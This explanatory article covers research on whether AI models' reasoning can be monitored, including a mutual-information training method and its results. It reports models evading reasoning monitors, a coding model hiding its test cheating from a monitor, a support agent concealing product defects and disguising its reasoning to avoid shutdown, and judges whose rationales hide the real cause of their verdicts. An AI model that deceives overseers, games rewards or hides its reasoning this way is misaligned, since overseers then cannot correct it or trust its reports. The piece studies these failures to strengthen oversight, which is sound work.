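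OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models like Astra could evade monitors that read their reasoning. It adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. When Astra worked on a secret mathematics problem alongside its assigned task, a monitor that could read both its reasoning and its actions always detected the secret work.

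Astra mostly evaded monitors on tasks it could do with little or no written reasoning. Financial Express reports that some of its successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning at all, only commands. Monitoring may therefore work poorly on judges, because choosing between two short answers probably takes little written reasoning too.

Controllability is still an indirect measure, because it shows what a model can do when instructed, and a developer who scores rationales doesn't instruct the judge to hide anything. Training can remove remarks about length from a judge's reasoning by making them less likely, even if the judge would fail every test of deliberate control. OpenAI similarly warns in its March study that low controllability doesn't guarantee high monitorability, because direct pressure on the reasoning could still damage it. High controllability doesn't prove evasion either.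 Inc. Russia, describing a study that OpenAI published in November 2026, reports that models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors.

### What reinforcement learning does to control

In March, OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning made reasoning harder to control. The controllability of OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, fell by more than a factor of ten during such training on mathematics. By contrast, Astra's control over its reasoning seems to have increased during training, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*.

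Length alone can't explain either result, although longer reasoning offers more chances to break an instruction. Anwar and colleagues cite an estimate that controllability is proportional to length raised to the power −0.368. By that estimate, doubling the length cuts controllability by only about 23%, and a tenfold drop would require reasoning about 500 times as long. The Astra figures already compare reasoning of similar length.

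The training reward may matter more. When Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to reach correct answers with shorter reasoning, controllability rose from 3.2% to 9.1%. After they corrected for the shorter text, it was still 6.1%. So reinforcement learning can push controllability in either direction, though this result comes from one model and one training run and is not direct evidence about Astra.

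OpenAI has given partly different explanations for why Astra became harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak, who attributed the change to a jump in intelligence rather than to changes in architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning. The study that Inc. Russia described two months later attributes it to growing ability, but also to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation.

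*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that monitorability can also improve during reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. The gains were negligible when the training tasks were too hard, and allowing longer reasoning could reduce them even when it improved performance. The study links the gains partly to the models' responses becoming less varied. A developer therefore can't predict how training will affect a judge's monitorability from the algorithm alone, and would have to measure it each time.

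Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reviewed tests that the UK's AI Security Institute runs on new models before release in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Asking a model to be easier to monitor may not work. OpenAI found that, when asked, Astra became less monitorable but seemed unable to become more monitorable. Anwar and colleagues instead train the model to write reasoning that is informative about its output. This training uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

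They measure informativeness by mutual information, which is how much uncertainty about one thing disappears when you learn another. Suppose a judge compares the same two answers many times. Half the time its scratchpad discusses factual errors in B, and it then chooses A in 90% of cases. The other half, it discusses B's vivid style and chooses A in only 10%. Overall it chooses A half the time, so someone who hasn't read the scratchpad can only guess. That uncertainty is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. For someone who has read it, the remaining uncertainty is

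−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits

The mutual information between the scratchpad and the verdict is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. It would be 0 if the judge chose A half the time whatever the scratchpad discussed, and 1 if a reader could always predict the verdict from the scratchpad.

In training, the model makes several attempts at each prompt, as in GRPO, and each attempt receives a reward based on

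log P(output | its own reasoning) − log (average of P(output | each attempt's reasoning))

Anwar and colleagues divide this by the length of the output. Before that division, a scratchpad about errors followed by a choice of A would score log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits in the example, because A is much more likely after this scratchpad than after the average one. The same scratchpad followed by B would score log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ −2.32 bits. The average of the two scores, weighted by how often each occurs, is again 0.531 bits.

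The training also gives the same reward to all attempts in the most informative quarter, so it mainly pushes the model to improve its least informative reasoning. It penalizes the model if a given piece of reasoning starts to lead to different outputs than it did before. Without that penalty, a judge could develop a private code, such as opening with "Let me see" whenever it was about to choose A. The penalty changes only the output, while the informativeness reward changes only the reasoning.

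People who want to keep all reasoning out of the reward would object that this still puts pressure on the private reasoning. Anwar and colleagues reply that unscored reasoning isn't safe either, because ordinary training shapes it to help the model produce good outputs and may not preserve the information a monitor needs. They also tested for one possible side effect and found that their training did not meaningfully improve the models' ability to control their reasoning.

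### Three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues tried the method on models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors. The first was the gpt-oss-120b model they had trained to reason briefly. A grader scored its reasoning from 0 to 4 for how complete and easy to follow it was. On difficult science questions, the combined score had fallen from 3.794 to 3.480. The new training recovered 56.3% of the loss and kept 80.2% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss.

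It is hard to tell from these percentages how large the recovery was. Another table in the paper gives the repaired model an average of 3.465 on the same science questions, slightly below the 3.480 reported for the damaged model, so the two sets of scores can't be directly comparable.

The second, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, had learned to cheat on programming tasks while hiding the cheating from a monitor that read its reasoning. The third was another copy of gpt-oss-120b, acting as a customer-support agent. It had learned from training documents to conceal product defects. The documents then described a monitor that would have it shut down if its reasoning revealed the concealment. The model learned to disguise its reasoning, even though the documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning.

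| Model | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after | Share the monitor caught before | Share the monitor caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer support | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The programming model also solved far more problems honestly, 48.6% against 11.2%, and the monitor's false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. But the monitor missed nearly two-thirds of the cheating that remained. Training without the penalty on changed outputs raised the share of cheating the monitor caught to 54.5%, but it also led the monitor to falsely flag 20.1% of honest work, and many more programs simply failed.

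Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways in which such training can make a model easier to monitor. In revelation, the model behaves as before but its reasoning now shows what it is doing, while in replacement both its reasoning and its behavior change. To see which had happened, they gave the damaged programming model reasoning written by the repaired ones. With that reasoning, it solved 47.6% of the problems honestly, compared with 12.0% with its own. Most of the improvement was therefore replacement. The damaged model could already write honest programs, and training made it more likely to produce the reasoning that led to them.

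Replacing a judge's hidden reasons with better ones can improve the judge. If it starts to look for factual errors and follows what it finds, its old preference for length does less harm. But an audit would need the hidden reasons behind the earlier verdicts, and replacement doesn't recover them. After training, the monitor caught a larger share of the remaining misbehaviour, which is better evidence that training reveals hidden reasons. It isn't proof, because the remaining cases are a different and much smaller set and may have been easier to spot from the start.

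The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting from the reasoning whether a model's response would be safe. The evidence from ethical judgments is weaker. The share of reasoning with at least one consequential piece rose from 15% to 18%, well within the margin of error, while the reasoning nearly doubled in length.

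### Does a prediction have to include the cause?

A judge's reasoning can predict its verdict perfectly without explaining it. If a judge chose A whenever its scratchpad contained only "I'm leaning towards A", and B otherwise, the scratchpad would carry a full bit of information about the verdict. The judges that Yan and Hewitt trained to favour Gemini did something close to this. Their reasoning often contained the scores they were about to give but rarely mentioned the brand that decided those scores.

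*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves that monitoring requires some mutual information between the reasoning and the output, but that this isn't sufficient, because a monitor may be unable to extract the information. Judges pose a further difficulty, since even a monitor that extracted all of it could predict the verdict without identifying the reason for it.

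The formula also gives no credit for stating a bias that decides a pair every time. Suppose the judge always chooses the longer answer. Anyone who knows this can predict the verdict from the two answers, so the scratchpad has no uncertainty left to remove, and its mutual information with the verdict is zero whether or not it mentions length. The reward can work only on pairs where the judge's verdict varies between attempts, and a strong, simple bias produces the fewest of those.

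The definition of the output also matters. Anwar and colleagues use everything the model writes after its reasoning, which for a judge would include the rationale. A judge could then raise its reward by drafting the rationale in its scratchpad. If that rationale cites historical errors to justify a choice made on length, the scratchpad would predict the rationale very well while giving the same false account. Using only the verdict would avoid this, but would leave little to predict.

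The method might still help indirectly. When a judge's verdict depends on what its checks find, the judge has a stronger incentive to write those findings down, so real checking often produces informative reasoning. Nobody appears to have tried the method on a judge trained with a rationale score.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) addresses causes more directly by training models on pairs of prompts that differ by a known intervention. One of its three training methods rewards the model according to a monitor's findings. Monitorability generally improved, but the amount depended on the method, the model and the monitor, and the study's two measures sometimes disagreed on individual tasks. A developer could build similar pairs for a judge, with and without a misleading label, and train the judge to mention the label when it changes the verdict.

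Such training rewards the judge for stating the cause, which mutual information alone does not. But developers have to think of the cause first. Anwar and colleagues chose a reward without labels or monitors because nobody can list in advance every behaviour worth catching. A developer who trained a judge to admit the influence of dates and authors' names could at least leave a third bias, such as answer length, out of the training and check whether the judge has also begun to mention it.
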